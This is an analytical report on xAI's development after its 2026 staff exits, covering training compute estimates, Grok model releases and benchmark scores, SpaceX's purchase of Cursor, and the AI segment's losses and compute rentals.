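Here L is the average penalty per token, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the penalty that training cannot remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow. With the paper's constants, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would have a penalty of about 1.84. E would account for 1.69 of this, and the limits on model size and data for about 0.075 each. Doubling either the parameters or the tokens would double the compute and lower the penalty by only about 0.015.

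Anyone can copy the formula, but the constants depend on the data and the design, so each laboratory has to fit its own. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues advised making a model 5.5 times larger for every tenfold increase in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues put the figure at about 3.2, with the rest of the compute going to more data. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the general size of the optimiser's steps. Engineers normally lower it over the course of a run, but the earlier experiments had not matched that schedule to the length of each run, which made short runs look worse than they should have. A detail like this, which an experienced researcher checks without being told to, led laboratories to spend two years building models that were too large for their data.

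Next the team chooses the number of layers, the learning rate, the batch size and many other settings. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters. Grok-1, which xAI published in 2024, has 314 billion parameters and uses about a quarter of them for any one token. A configuration file records every value the team chose, but not which others it tried or which of the chosen values are fragile.

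To launch the run, engineers split the model and the data across thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. One slow chip can delay all the others. Software that works on a small cluster may fail on a large one, as xAI's did at around 30,000 chips.

After that, much of the job is diagnosing failures. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours. Most came from faulty hardware. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would stop after about every 30 minutes of running. If each stop lost ten minutes, the cluster would be working only three quarters of the time.

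Other failures are harder to recognise because the hardware keeps working while the penalty suddenly jumps. Chowdhery and colleagues (2022) saw this about 20 times while training Google's *PaLM*. They went back to a saved copy of the model from about 100 steps before each jump and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data, and the jump did not recur. The cause was some combination of those batches and the state of the model at that moment, rather than bad data alone, because the same batches caused no jump when fed to a different saved copy. The remedy is published, but it takes practice to know whether a particular jump needs it or will pass by itself.

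Laboratories can write more of this knowledge down. Meta published the logbook its engineers kept while training a model called OPT in 2022, which records restarts and changes to the learning rate. Keeping such a log takes time, and a team working to Musk's deadlines may have had little to spare. New staff could in principle recover what the people who left knew by repeating the old experiments, but this would take weeks and a good deal of compute.

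### Whether chips or people were scarcer

A simple rule gives the compute needed for a training run:

compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is now the number of parameters active per token, and D is again the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter per token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition. Learning from the error adds about four more, because the software works backwards through the model and does about twice as much arithmetic. The rule leaves out some work, such as relating the tokens of a long text to one another, but it is close enough for planning. For Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches Meta's figure.

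Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The company has not published the corresponding figures for Grok. If 100,000 chips each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the cluster would perform 4 × 10^19 a second and finish in 300,000 seconds, or about 3.5 days.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

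| Case | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|
| The illustration | 3.5 days |
| Each chip sustains a quarter of the speed | 14 days |
| Seven equal runs share the cluster | 24 days |
| 1.5 trillion active parameters | 52 days |

The second row is relevant to Michael Nicolls's complaint in April about poor training performance. If the company's chips were running at a quarter of a reasonable speed, better software would have added as much computing power as 300,000 more chips. The company was losing the kind of engineers who improve that software.

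The third row is close to what the company was attempting. On 8 April Musk said that Colossus II was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). That is a lot of large runs for what was probably a small team, since each needs its own design decisions and somebody to watch it.

By May, people who could turn chips into good models were probably scarcer than the chips. A company short of chips would hardly have agreed to supply Anthropic with about 325,000 of them. SpaceX may have rented them out for the money, but it could do so only because its own researchers were not using them. The strongest argument that chips were scarcer is that the rule covers only one successful run. Small experiments, failed attempts and the reinforcement learning that follows also use compute, and a laboratory with more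 chips can try more ideas.

### The models released since

On 25 May, less than two weeks after the exits became public, Musk posted on X that V9-Medium, a base model with 1.5 trillion parameters, had finished training. PCWPlus.hu's *Névleg is összeolvadt a SpaceX és az xAi* reproduces the post, in which he wrote that the test results looked good and that the company had added a lot of data from the coding tool Cursor in supplementary training. He expected a public release in two to three weeks.

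V9 was three times the size of V8, which had about 0.5 trillion parameters. The team had also adapted it to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the Hopper chips that ran V8. According to Coinlive, Musk gave an early favourable assessment of results from before the Cursor data was added, but he gave no scores. If his assessment was accurate, the pretraining team had produced a good base model without that data.

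Grok 4.5 went into private testing at SpaceX and Tesla in late June. Musk said then that it performed close to Anthropic's Claude Opus and perhaps better, and promised a new model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year (Prokerala, *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla*, 2026). SpaceXAI released it publicly in early July, three to four weeks later than Musk had forecast in May. It was the first Grok model trained with Cursor (Moon, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, 2026).

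Two more models came out by the end of September, and a third was still being tested in early December. The scores in the table are from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent company that runs many tests on each model and combines the results.

| Model | Public release | Base model | Index score in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Early July | V9, 1.5 trillion parameters | 56 |
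| Grok 4.6 | 12 August | Size not announced | 61 |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | "New, larger" than Grok 4.6's | Not yet released |
| Grok 4.8 | Still in testing on 7 December | Reportedly 2.5 trillion parameters | Not yet released |

Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) placed the August model, Grok 4.6, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with 63 points, and Claude Fable 5, with 62, scored higher. The earlier Grok 4.3 had scored 38.

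Grok 4.6 did best on agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. On a set of long office tasks, it averaged about 53 turns to Opus 5's 103, though Opus 5 did the work better. Grok 4.6 also cost less than half as much per token. *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), by the app-tracking firm Apptopia, notes that the company had intended the model for long-running agents.

Three months after the exits became public, the company had a model within two points of the world's best. Most people would have predicted a worse result from the news in May.

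The evidence for Grok 4.7 is weaker because it comes from SpaceXAI itself. The company's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) compares the model with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and with GPT-5.6 Sol on seven tests. Grok 4.7 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on five and Fable 5.1 on three. Its largest lead over Fable 5.1 was in legal work, at 19.6% to 6.7%. Fable 5.1 led 57.9% to 38.0% on software tasks that take hours at a command line.

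The company reported Elo ratings for long office tasks, with Grok 4.7 at 1,657 points and Fable 5.1 at 1,678. On the usual Elo scale, a model that trails by *d* points wins 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) of its comparisons, so judges would prefer Grok 4.7's work to Fable 5.1's about 47% of the time. They would prefer it to Grok 4.6's about 65% of the time.

The company chose which tests to publish and which rivals to include. One of the seven tests came from Cursor, which SpaceX was buying or already owned. The main comparison used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, appeared only in some separate charts, and Grok 4.7 beat it in the chart on professional work. Even so, the company published several results in which Grok clearly lost. Grok was also much cheaper, at $6 per million output tokens compared with $50 for Fable 5.1.

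By November the August ranking was out of date because Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. When a user on X asked on 10 November whether Grok 4.8 could beat it, Musk answered "Not as good" and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece. Grok 4.8 was the company's best unreleased model, but it had not finished training. Musk usually overstates what Grok can do, so this admission is more believable than the June claim about matching Opus.

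### Which model is the better test

Grok 4.5 is weak evidence of how the exits affected pretraining. Its base model had finished training by 25 May, so a run of several weeks would have started in April or earlier, after the team had chosen the data and the design. Zhuang, Kroiss and others who left between February and May may therefore have done much of the work, and the remaining staff may mostly have had to keep the run going.

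Grok 4.6 was released about five weeks after Grok 4.5, with the same basic price and context window. This suggests, but does not prove, that the company trained the V9 base further instead of making a new one. If so, Grok 4.6's five-point gain shows that the post-training staff were skilled. They may not have been the people who did the pretraining, and their success would not show that the company could still produce a base model without its former experts.

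Grok 4.7 is better evidence of the remaining team's work, because it had a new base model. It was released four months after the middle of May, which was enough time for the team to have done most of the training. But the base model could also have been one of the seven models already in training in April. Part of Grok 4.7's improvement came from a longer run of reinforcement learning on harder tasks, so its scores do not measure the quality of the base model alone.

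Grok 4.8 is the best test of the four. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026), it had completed pretraining by 10 November, six months after the exits became public. The company had also replaced much of the software the old team used. Musk said engineers had replaced JAX, a Google library for building and training models, and SGLang, a program for running them, with new systems in C and C++. 凤凰网 reported that the rewrite took six to eight months, covered pretraining and later stages, and involved engineers who had written software for Starlink and Starship.

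Counting back from November puts the start of that project between March and May, around the time the pretraining team was losing its leaders. The rewrite may have been a response to the poor training performance Nicolls had found. It also made the company less dependent on people who understood the old code. The work was slow, and Musk named it as one reason Grok 4.8 took longer than planned. A larger team might have released new models on the old software while it built the replacement.

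Musk said that Grok 4.8's test scores were rising during reinforcement learning but that he was not impressed by its current state. He planned to give some users access that week and then spend one or two weeks on refinements. *Grok 4.8* (Schock, 2026) noted on 6 December that this period had passed without a general release and that no reliable comparison with rival models existed. A rumoured launch on 9 December was based on one user's reading of a faint "9" in a teaser image.

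The gaps between releases have also grown. Grok 4.7 followed Grok 4.6 after 40 days, but Grok 4.8 was still in beta on 7 December, 77 days after Grok 4.7. The company has missed its target of a new model every month, even if all three models it released count as trained from scratch. A missed target is weak evidence by itself, because Musk sets deadlines that he expects to miss half the time.

Grok 5 may seem like a good test because Musk has staked more on it than on any other model. In November 2025 he said it would have 6 trillion parameters and be the smartest AI in the world on every measure. The company planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. In November 2026 Musk said it might overtake Opus 5.5 in two or three months, which would make it about a year late.

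Most of that delay came after the exits, but the exits cannot explain all of it. Many of the people in The Information's count may still have been at work when the first quarter ended on 31 March, and a model due by then should have been nearly finished when SpaceX bought the company in February. The plans have also changed. In August Musk said that Grok 5 would learn from all the data SpaceX had produced in 25 years, and he has not said whether the 6-trillion or the 10-trillion model will be called Grok 5. Part of the design probably dates from the old team and the data from the new one, so it would be hard to attribute a good or bad result to either.

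Grok 4.8's quality would not by itself show how much harm the exits had done, because data from Cursor and engineers borrowed from SpaceX would have contributed to a strong model, and a weak one might reflect problems with new software more than a lack of talent. It would still show what the company could do after two heads of pretraining had left. The company has clearly not given up on building leading models, because it went on to train larger ones. By early December, it had not published results that would show whether it can still build a base model as good as its rivals'.

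## Replacing the lost staff and buying Cursor

The company's first prominent replacements were coding specialists rather than pretraining experts. In March 2026, The Information reported that xAI was hiring Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, two senior leaders at Cursor. Both were to report directly to Musk. Cursor, a San Francisco company legally named Anysphere, makes software that helps programmers write and edit code with AI models. By August 2026, SpaceX owned Cursor.

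### Hiring in March

At a conference that week, Musk said he expected Grok to catch up with its rivals in coding and overtake them by "the middle of this year". That was later than the May deadline he had set for staff in February.

Musk also apologised to people xAI had turned down. He and Baris Akis, the head of talent, would review old interviews and contact promising candidates, according to Particle.news' *Musk Begins xAI Rebuild After Founder Exodus and Coding Shortfalls*. This is a cheap way to recruit, since the company already has notes on these people and knows they once wanted the job. But the best of them had probably found work elsewhere, and xAI was contacting candidates in the same weeks that its dismissals were in the news.

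By late March the company had added nearly a dozen people, including Milich and Ginsberg (Particle.news' *xAI's last original cofounder leaves as Musk rebuilds under SpaceX*). It lost dozens of people between February and April, so it was not replacing them one for one.

### The weakness in coding

xAI had spent months trying to sell Grok to businesses as a coding tool, but some of its own staff preferred Anthropic's Claude. People familiar with the matter also said that some SpaceX engineers had been slow to adopt Grok for technical work because rival tools were more effective, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026).

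These customers were unusually well informed. They could presumably use Grok for free, and their employer wanted it to succeed. When they chose a competitor's product anyway, xAI also lost the complaints and corrections that would have helped it improve its own.

The report covers only "certain staffers" and gives no number. Pearl made it sound more general, writing that even the xAI employees who liked coding with AI did not use Grok. Engineers at any laboratory may try rival tools to assess the competition, so the preference of the SpaceX engineers, who were not building a competing product, is probably the better evidence.

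### The April agreement

On 19 April, SpaceX obtained an exclusive option to buy Cursor. Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?* took this date from the later merger agreement. SpaceX's *S-1/A* describes the deal's two parts. Under a compute agreement, SpaceX would supply Cursor with GPU capacity, and the companies would work together on existing models, including Grok, and perhaps on new ones. The option agreement let SpaceX buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares or pay to decline the purchase.

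If SpaceX had walked away from the deal, it would have owed Cursor $10 billion, made up of a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion in deferred fees for services. Cursor could also claim both fees if it ended the agreement over a serious breach by SpaceX.

SpaceX would owe $10 billion if it declined to buy Cursor, so buying it would cost only $50 billion more. That was roughly what other investors thought Cursor was worth. According to PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor 60 billion more reasons to question the AI thesis* (2026), it had reportedly been raising $2 billion at a $50 billion valuation. SpaceX could also buy Cursor with new shares. Once it had listed, it would have had to pay the $10 billion in fees in cash, using up more than a tenth of what it raised in the listing.

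The formula fixed the value of those shares, so their number depended on SpaceX's share price. SpaceX would divide $60 billion by its average closing price over the seven trading days before completion. That comes to about 299 million shares at $201, roughly the share price when SpaceX announced the purchase, and about 444 million at the $135 offer price. The formula protected Cursor's owners against a fall in SpaceX's share price before completion, at the expense of SpaceX's other shareholders.

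PitchBook's analysts thought the purchase depended on whether Cursor could use Colossus to train a coding model as good as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. They expected SpaceX to abandon the purchase if the model did not show promise. SpaceX decided before outsiders could see such a model. Grok 4.5, the first Grok trained with Cursor, came out in July. SpaceX's managers may have seen encouraging internal results, because V9-Medium, the base model with added Cursor data, had finished training in May.

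### From office visits to a purchase

Within weeks of the option, Cursor employees were visiting xAI's offices to meet staff and discuss their work. Two people with direct knowledge of the companies told The Information that new departures followed, including a round of cuts on a Friday. Some of those who left are probably among the more than 50 people Wayt counted in May in *The SpaceXAI Exodus*.

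The order of events does not show that Cursor's staff chose whom to cut. They may have asked xAI employees about their work because two companies that plan to train models together need to know who does what. But the employees had seen managers from SpaceX and Tesla review their colleagues' work in March and then dismiss several of them. When people from a company that SpaceX might buy asked about their work, some could reasonably have concluded that Cursor's staff would replace them.

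SpaceX announced its purchase of Cursor on 16 June, four days after SpaceX shares began trading (Bonifacic, 2026, *SpaceX is buying AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion*). Cursor's employees celebrated on Slack with rocket emojis. The sale was complete by 15 August (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*), and two days later Cursor's staff began moving to SpaceXAI's Slack.

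### What SpaceX got for $60 billion

The $60 billion price was far too high for recruitment alone. The same money could pay 1,000 researchers $10 million a year for six years. SpaceX was also buying Cursor's business, its customers and the data they produce.

Cursor ended its last financial year with $3.1 billion in total assets, including $2.7 billion in cash, and owed about $550 million (Garfinkle, 2026, *SpaceX’s IPO filing is full of surprises*). Its net assets of roughly $2.55 billion equal about 4% of the purchase price.

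SpaceX told investors that it particularly valued the data from Cursor's users, including their prompts, revisions and decisions about how to structure software. Finished code is easy to find online, but records of how people arrived at it are much rarer. In Cursor, a programmer asks for a change, the model proposes one, and the programmer accepts, edits or rejects it. Tests may later show whether the code works. The record contains a realistic task, an attempt and a judgement of that attempt, which is what reinforcement learning requires.

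Suppose engineers give a model 3 points for each suggestion a programmer accepts, −1 for each one rejected and nothing for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns 3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1 points on average. That is positive only when *p* is above one quarter, so the model learns to make only suggestions that are more likely than that to be accepted. A weakness of this method is that busy programmers also accept code that merely looks right. SpaceX's use of the data also depends on what Cursor's customers have agreed to.

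Those customers had been able to use OpenAI's models inside Cursor. On 28 August, 13 days after news of the completed sale, OpenAI told SpaceX it would withdraw the models and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. It wrote that it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, because Musk's companies had violated contracts before (OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026)). OpenAI also had other reasons to withdraw, since it competes with Grok and Cursor and has fought Musk in court. The purchase put at risk part of what SpaceX was paying for, because programmers who prefer OpenAI's models have less reason to stay with an editor that doesn't offer them.

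Cursor contributed $608 million to SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, about 8% of the $7.56 billion that Gerut reported for the whole AI segment. Estimates of its annual revenue before the sale differ widely. PitchBook used $2 billion, while Barchart's *SpaceX to acquire AI coding startup Cursor in $60 billion deal* gave about $2.6 billion. Sacra's *SpaceX Buys Cursor to Own Coding Stack* estimated $4 billion by May, up from about $100 million at the end of 2024.

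The table compares each figure with the price. The last two rows convert the third-quarter revenue to a yearly rate, first assuming that $608 million covers the whole quarter and then assuming that it covers only the 47 days from 15 August.

| Basis | Revenue per year | Price divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|
| PitchBook, after the April option | $2 billion | 30 |
| Sacra, May | $4 billion | 15 |
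| Barchart, June | $2.6 billion | 23 |
| Third quarter, whole quarter | $2.4 billion | 25 |
| Third quarter, from 15 August | $4.7 billion | 13 |

A buyer normally counts an acquired company's revenue only from the day the deal closes, which makes the last row more likely and Sacra's estimate more believable. If so, SpaceX bought a business that was still growing quickly. That growth doesn't show that the business was profitable, however, because a company that makes a coding tool has to pay for the computing its models use.

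### Musk's address to Cursor's staff

Musk first spoke to all of Cursor's staff around the day the deal closed. According to the insiders' account that Pearl summarised, he admitted that xAI had fallen behind, described Tesla and SpaceX as dominant in their markets, and said he "wasn't used to losing". He also apparently praised Anthropic, whose coding tool Cursor's staff now had to beat.

Musk added that AI would certainly become too advanced for humans to control, so SpaceX needed to build it before other companies did. That conclusion does not follow, because a company cannot control an uncontrollable technology by building it first. He may have meant that the first builder could still influence how the technology turns out.

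The speech gave Cursor's staff a clear and important job. It was less encouraging for people who had trained Grok before the sale, who heard that the company was relying on the newcomers to catch up. SpaceX urged its new employees to visit its Silicon Valley offices and read *Liftoff*, a book about the company's desperate early years.

### Engineers from Tesla

The company also moved Tesla engineers from Digital Optimus, Tesla's counterpart to the Macrohard agent, to the main Grok model. They were a reasonable choice for some of the vacant work because people who train driving software know how to prepare huge amounts of data and run large training jobs. However, video from cars presents different problems from text and code.

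Transfers like this are faster than outside hiring, but they take engineers away from another project. Work on computer-using agents continued. In early December, Musk showed "Groktimus", which combines Grok with Tesla's driving and robot vision technology to operate a computer in real time (함, 2026, *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속*). Foreign media quoted in the article wanted more technical verification, and a live demonstration of the system playing one game is little evidence of how well it would do office work.

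### Can a product team replace model builders?

Buying Cursor addressed the weakness Musk complained about most. A base model becomes good at coding largely through post-training, and Cursor knew from watching programmers use AI which tasks matter and where models fail. Its employees had also worked together before, unlike a dozen people recruited separately. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, both released after the collaboration began, scored far higher than Grok 4.3 in independent tests, though some of that gain came from a larger base model.

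The purchase did much less to replace Juntang Zhuang and Manuel Kroiss. Cursor's users can show what good code looks like, but not how to set the learning rate for a model with trillions of parameters or why a run on 100,000 chips has become unstable. PitchBook treated Cursor's ability to train a leading model on Colossus as the main uncertainty in the deal. SpaceX would have had little need for the option to wait before deciding if Cursor had already proved it could do so.

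Sacra's comparison with Starlink suggests why SpaceX might accept this. SpaceX first sold rocket launches, then used its own rockets to build an internet service and kept more of the profit. Cursor could likewise give Colossus a popular product to run. On this view, Grok only has to be good enough and cheap enough for Cursor's customers. But Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding tools built on their own models, so Cursor would struggle to retain demanding customers if Grok stayed clearly behind those models.

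In September, Grok 4.7 still trailed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on long software tasks, so Musk had missed his mid-year target for coding. However, Cursor's staff had been part of the company for only five weeks by then.

### Whether Cursor's people have stayed

The Information reported in late August that 45 people had left Cursor since April. Cursor had also been hiring heavily, and its total headcount had grown. The 45 may include sales or support staff, so the figure is not directly comparable with the count of Grok's model builders.

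Forty-five people left Cursor in the 127 days between the option and the August report. That would match the pace J. Daniel Kim found at acquired start-ups if Cursor had around 390 employees, and would be slower if it had more. These people left before the sale or within days of it, so the figure is of almost no use for predicting how many employees will stay under Musk.

It is unclear whether Cursor's founders and leading researchers have stayed. If they have left, SpaceX would still have Cursor's software and past data, but it would again be short of people who know how to use that data to build a better model.

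## The AI business's losses, its computing rentals and Musk's defence

SpaceX could buy Cursor with its own shares, but it needed cash to pay for chips and electricity. In 2025 the AI segment had revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of $6.4 billion, so its costs came to about $3 for every $1 of revenue. SpaceX's internet business, which includes Starlink, had operating income of $4.4 billion that year, about 70% of the AI loss.

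### Where the 2025 loss came from

The loss covers more than Grok, because the segment also sells advertising on X, subscriptions to X and licences to use X's data. SpaceX said in its prospectus that X had brought in substantially all of the segment's revenue in 2023 and 2024.

SpaceX did not report Grok's 2025 revenue separately, but it can be roughly estimated from the changes since 2024. Revenue grew by $581 million, of which advertising contributed $116 million, data licences $88 million, and subscriptions to X and Grok $365 million. Everything else, including fees from businesses that connect their software to Grok, added only $12 million. Even if all the growth in subscriptions and other revenue came from Grok, it earned about $377 million, or 12% of the segment's revenue. It could have earned more only if some of X's own income had shrunk. X's paid tiers also include Grok features,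 which makes it hard to divide subscription revenue between the two.

So most of the revenue came from a social network, while most of the costs came from building AI.

| 2025 | Amount | What it mainly covers |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3,201 million | Advertising, subscriptions, data licences, access to Grok |
| Cost of revenue | $2,178 million | Running X and Grok for users, payments to creators |
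| Research and development | $5,064 million | Chips, power, cloud computing and staff for training Grok |
| Selling and administration | $1,827 million | Sales, legal work, content moderation, offices |
| Restructuring | $487 million | Settlements with former Twitter employees |
| Operating loss | $6,355 million | |

The restructuring charge stems from layoffs at Twitter in 2022, before xAI existed. Research and development is the largest cost and more than quadrupled in a year. Of the $3.9 billion increase, $1.7 billion came from the falling value of chips, $1.4 billion from cloud computing and other infrastructure, and $0.8 billion from staff and overheads.

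Cutting researchers could therefore reduce the loss only slightly. Assuming each of the 50 people in The Information's count cost the company $2 million a year, their departure would have saved $100 million, or less than 2% of the 2025 loss. In the first quarter of 2026, when most of the remaining co-founders left, the segment's research payroll was $262 million higher than a year earlier.

The operating loss also leaves out most of the $12.7 billion that the segment spent on data centres and equipment in 2025. Companies record such purchases as assets and spread the cost over the years they expect to use them, which is called depreciation. A $40,000 chip that lasts four years adds $10,000 a year to costs. Part of the $12.7 billion is already in the 2025 loss and the rest will reduce profits in later years, so adding it all to the $6.4 billion loss would count some of the spending twice.

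A better estimate of the cash the segment used starts with its operating loss and excludes $3.6 billion of depreciation and similar charges and $1.1 billion of staff pay in shares, neither of which SpaceX paid in cash that year. SpaceX's own measure also excludes the restructuring charge, which leaves a loss of $1.2 billion. Adding the $12.7 billion of capital spending brings the estimate to about $14 billion, before interest and any settlements with the former Twitter staff.

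### Renting Colossus to Anthropic and Google

SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for access to the Colossus data centres, according to The Standard's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble*. That is $15 billion a year, nearly five times what the whole segment earned in 2025.

The payments began more slowly. SiliconANGLE (2026) put second-quarter revenue from cloud agreements at $1.6 billion. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* noted that a buyer SpaceX called only "Customer B" provided 19.5% of the company's total revenue that quarter, and judged that this was Anthropic. That share of the $7.8 billion total is about $1.5 billion. Two months at the full rate would have been $2.5 billion, so Anthropic probably received the capacity in stages or paid less at first.

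SpaceX then sold more computing to its first customer, Anthropic, and found new customers. ICT Business names Google and the AI company Reflection AI among its customers. Google pays $920 million a month, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026). By November, Anthropic was spending about $3.1 billion a month, according to *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026), which cites The New York Times. At those rates, the two companies together pay about $48 billion a year.

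SpaceX cannot count on all of this rental income for long, because Google can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027. Three months of Google's payments come to less than $2.8 billion, compared with the AI segment's capital spending of $16.4 billion in the third quarter. Musk says Google wants more computing capacity. That may well be true, but Google could still leave next year if it has enough chips of its own by then.

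Anthropic and Google also make models that compete with Grok. Renting chips to them helps them train those models, and is unlikely to have reassured Grok's researchers about their own project. But chips lose value whether or not anyone uses them, and SpaceX can spend the rental income on Grok. Anthropic might also have found much of the capacity elsewhere. If so, refusing the deal would have lost SpaceX the income without slowing its rival much.

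### Musk's defence in May

News of the Anthropic agreement raised doubts about whether xAI was still a serious competitor. Musk replied on X that it remained to be seen whether xAI was the best, "but I will never give up. Never." He called the rental a short-term deal and said SpaceX could reclaim the capacity: "We might need it back at some point." He also compared xAI with SpaceX, which he said had "achieved nothing of note after 3 years" and had been "written off as dead after 6 years". He asked people to see where things stood in another three years (May 2029).

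SpaceX has not visibly taken capacity back. Anthropic's monthly payment was about two and a half times as high in November as under the first terms. The higher payment doesn't prove that Grok's developers had fewer chips, because SpaceX was also building quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX's compute capacity grew from 0.4 to 1.4 gigawatts in the year to mid-2026. The company also later trained larger versions of Grok.

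The dates in Musk's comparison are correct. SpaceX began in 2002 and first reached orbit in 2008, so it had not completed an orbital launch after three years, or even five. After three years, xAI had a widely used chatbot and some of the world's largest data centres. On this evidence, Musk is right that a slow start does not prove that a company will fail.

But the early SpaceX put much less money at risk. SpaceX says it has raised a little over $9 billion from shareholders since 2002 to develop its rockets and Starlink. The AI segment's capital spending was well over that amount in each of the second and third quarters of 2026. Investors in a small rocket company could lose all their money without much wider damage, but a failure in AI could use up the profits of a successful satellite business.

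Three years may also be too short for the test Musk proposed. The rocket business became consistently profitable in 2018, 16 years after SpaceX began, and the internet business in 2023, four years after SpaceX started deploying Starlink satellites. Both dates use SpaceX's adjusted measure, which excludes depreciation and several other costs. Starlink is the more encouraging precedent because it grew inside an established company, as Grok now does. But Starlink had the unusual advantage that SpaceX owned the rockets Starlink's competitors needed to reach orbit. SpaceX also owns the data centres that train Grok, but it now rents them to Grok's competitors.

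Musk did not say what would count as success. If it means revenue for the AI segment, SpaceX could succeed just by renting out computing power, even if hardly anyone used Grok. That also weakens the promise never to give up. The early SpaceX risked running out of money, whereas Grok's developers have a rich parent company, and the greater danger for them is that it finds a more profitable use for their chips.

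### The first profit

The segment went from a large loss to a small profit within two quarters. The table combines figures from SpaceX's prospectus with those SiliconANGLE, Fortune, Gerut and EconoTimes took from the company's later results.

| Period | Revenue | Operating result | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, full year | $3.20 billion | −$6.36 billion | $12.7 billion |
| 2026, first quarter | $0.82 billion | −$2.47 billion | $7.7 billion |
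| 2026, second quarter | $2.56 billion | −$1.26 billion | $15.8 billion |
| 2026, third quarter | $7.56 billion | +$0.43 billion | $16.4 billion |

The AI segment's third-quarter profit of $431 million fits the company-wide results that Gerut reported. SpaceX had operating income of $2.79 billion, of which the internet business earned $2.37 billion. That leaves about $420 million for AI and rockets, so the rocket business must have roughly broken even. Over the first nine months of 2026, the AI segment still had an operating loss of $3.3 billion.

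The profit does not show that Grok makes money. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) breaks the revenue into $538 million from advertising and $7.02 billion from "solutions and infrastructure". The second category combines Grok subscriptions with Cursor, data licences and data-centre rentals.

Computing rentals brought in an estimated $6 billion in the third quarter, roughly four fifths of the segment's revenue. The estimate subtracts $0.61 billion from Cursor and assumes that other revenue outside cloud agreements stayed at its second-quarter level of about $0.96 billion. The true rental figure is probably a little lower, because SpaceX said that more people had adopted Grok, which would have raised that other revenue.

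Whether the rest of the segment (Grok, X and Cursor) made money depends on how much of the rent was profit. If *r* is the share of the rent left after paying for the rented chips, their buildings and their electricity, the combined result for those three businesses was about 0.43 − 6*r* billion dollars.

| Share of the rent that was profit | Profit on rentals | Result for Grok, X and Cursor |
|---|---|---|
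| 7% | $0.4 billion | About zero |
| 25% | $1.5 billion | −$1.1 billion |
| 50% | $3.0 billion | −$2.6 billion |

Grok, X and Cursor could have made a combined profit only if SpaceX kept less than about 7% of the rent as profit. SpaceX would have little reason to invest so heavily in data centres for such a thin margin, so the three together very probably lost money. Grok's share of that loss is unknown, because Cursor may have lost money too.

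The rentals may become less profitable as depreciation on new construction rises. The segment spent $40 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026. If everything it bought lasts five years, depreciation on those purchases alone will reach $2 billion a quarter once all of it is in use. The third-quarter results include only part of that, since companies start depreciating equipment when it is ready for use, not when they pay for it.

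The cash figures look worse than the operating profit. Peers, in *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises*, calculated that SpaceX as a whole burned $16 billion in the second quarter, about twice its revenue. Its shares fell 11% after those results, according to The Next Web. SiliconANGLE blamed capital spending, which was $18.4 billion across the company, compared with the roughly $13 billion analysts had expected.

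SpaceX's rental income is due to rise. At their November rates, Anthropic and Google would pay about $12 billion a quarter, twice the estimated total for the third quarter. That would be more than half of SpaceX's revenue if its other businesses stayed the same size.

SpaceX would then depend on whether its tenants can find enough paying customers. Craig Moffett, an analyst at MoffettNathanson, argued in an October interview that the AI boom ultimately needs businesses outside the technology industry to pay for AI. SpaceX has not said how much of the segment's revenue comes from such businesses. If Anthropic's customers cut their spending, Anthropic would need fewer chips, and SpaceX would still have to pay for the data centres.

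### What a chip has to earn

Musk could also compare the engineers' work with what the company's chips would earn if rented out. In November, he warned that renting out chips might be more profitable than developing new AI, according to Udinmwen, who also reported the threat to fire anyone who wasted GPUs. Musk had also reportedly renamed the engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete" (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026)).

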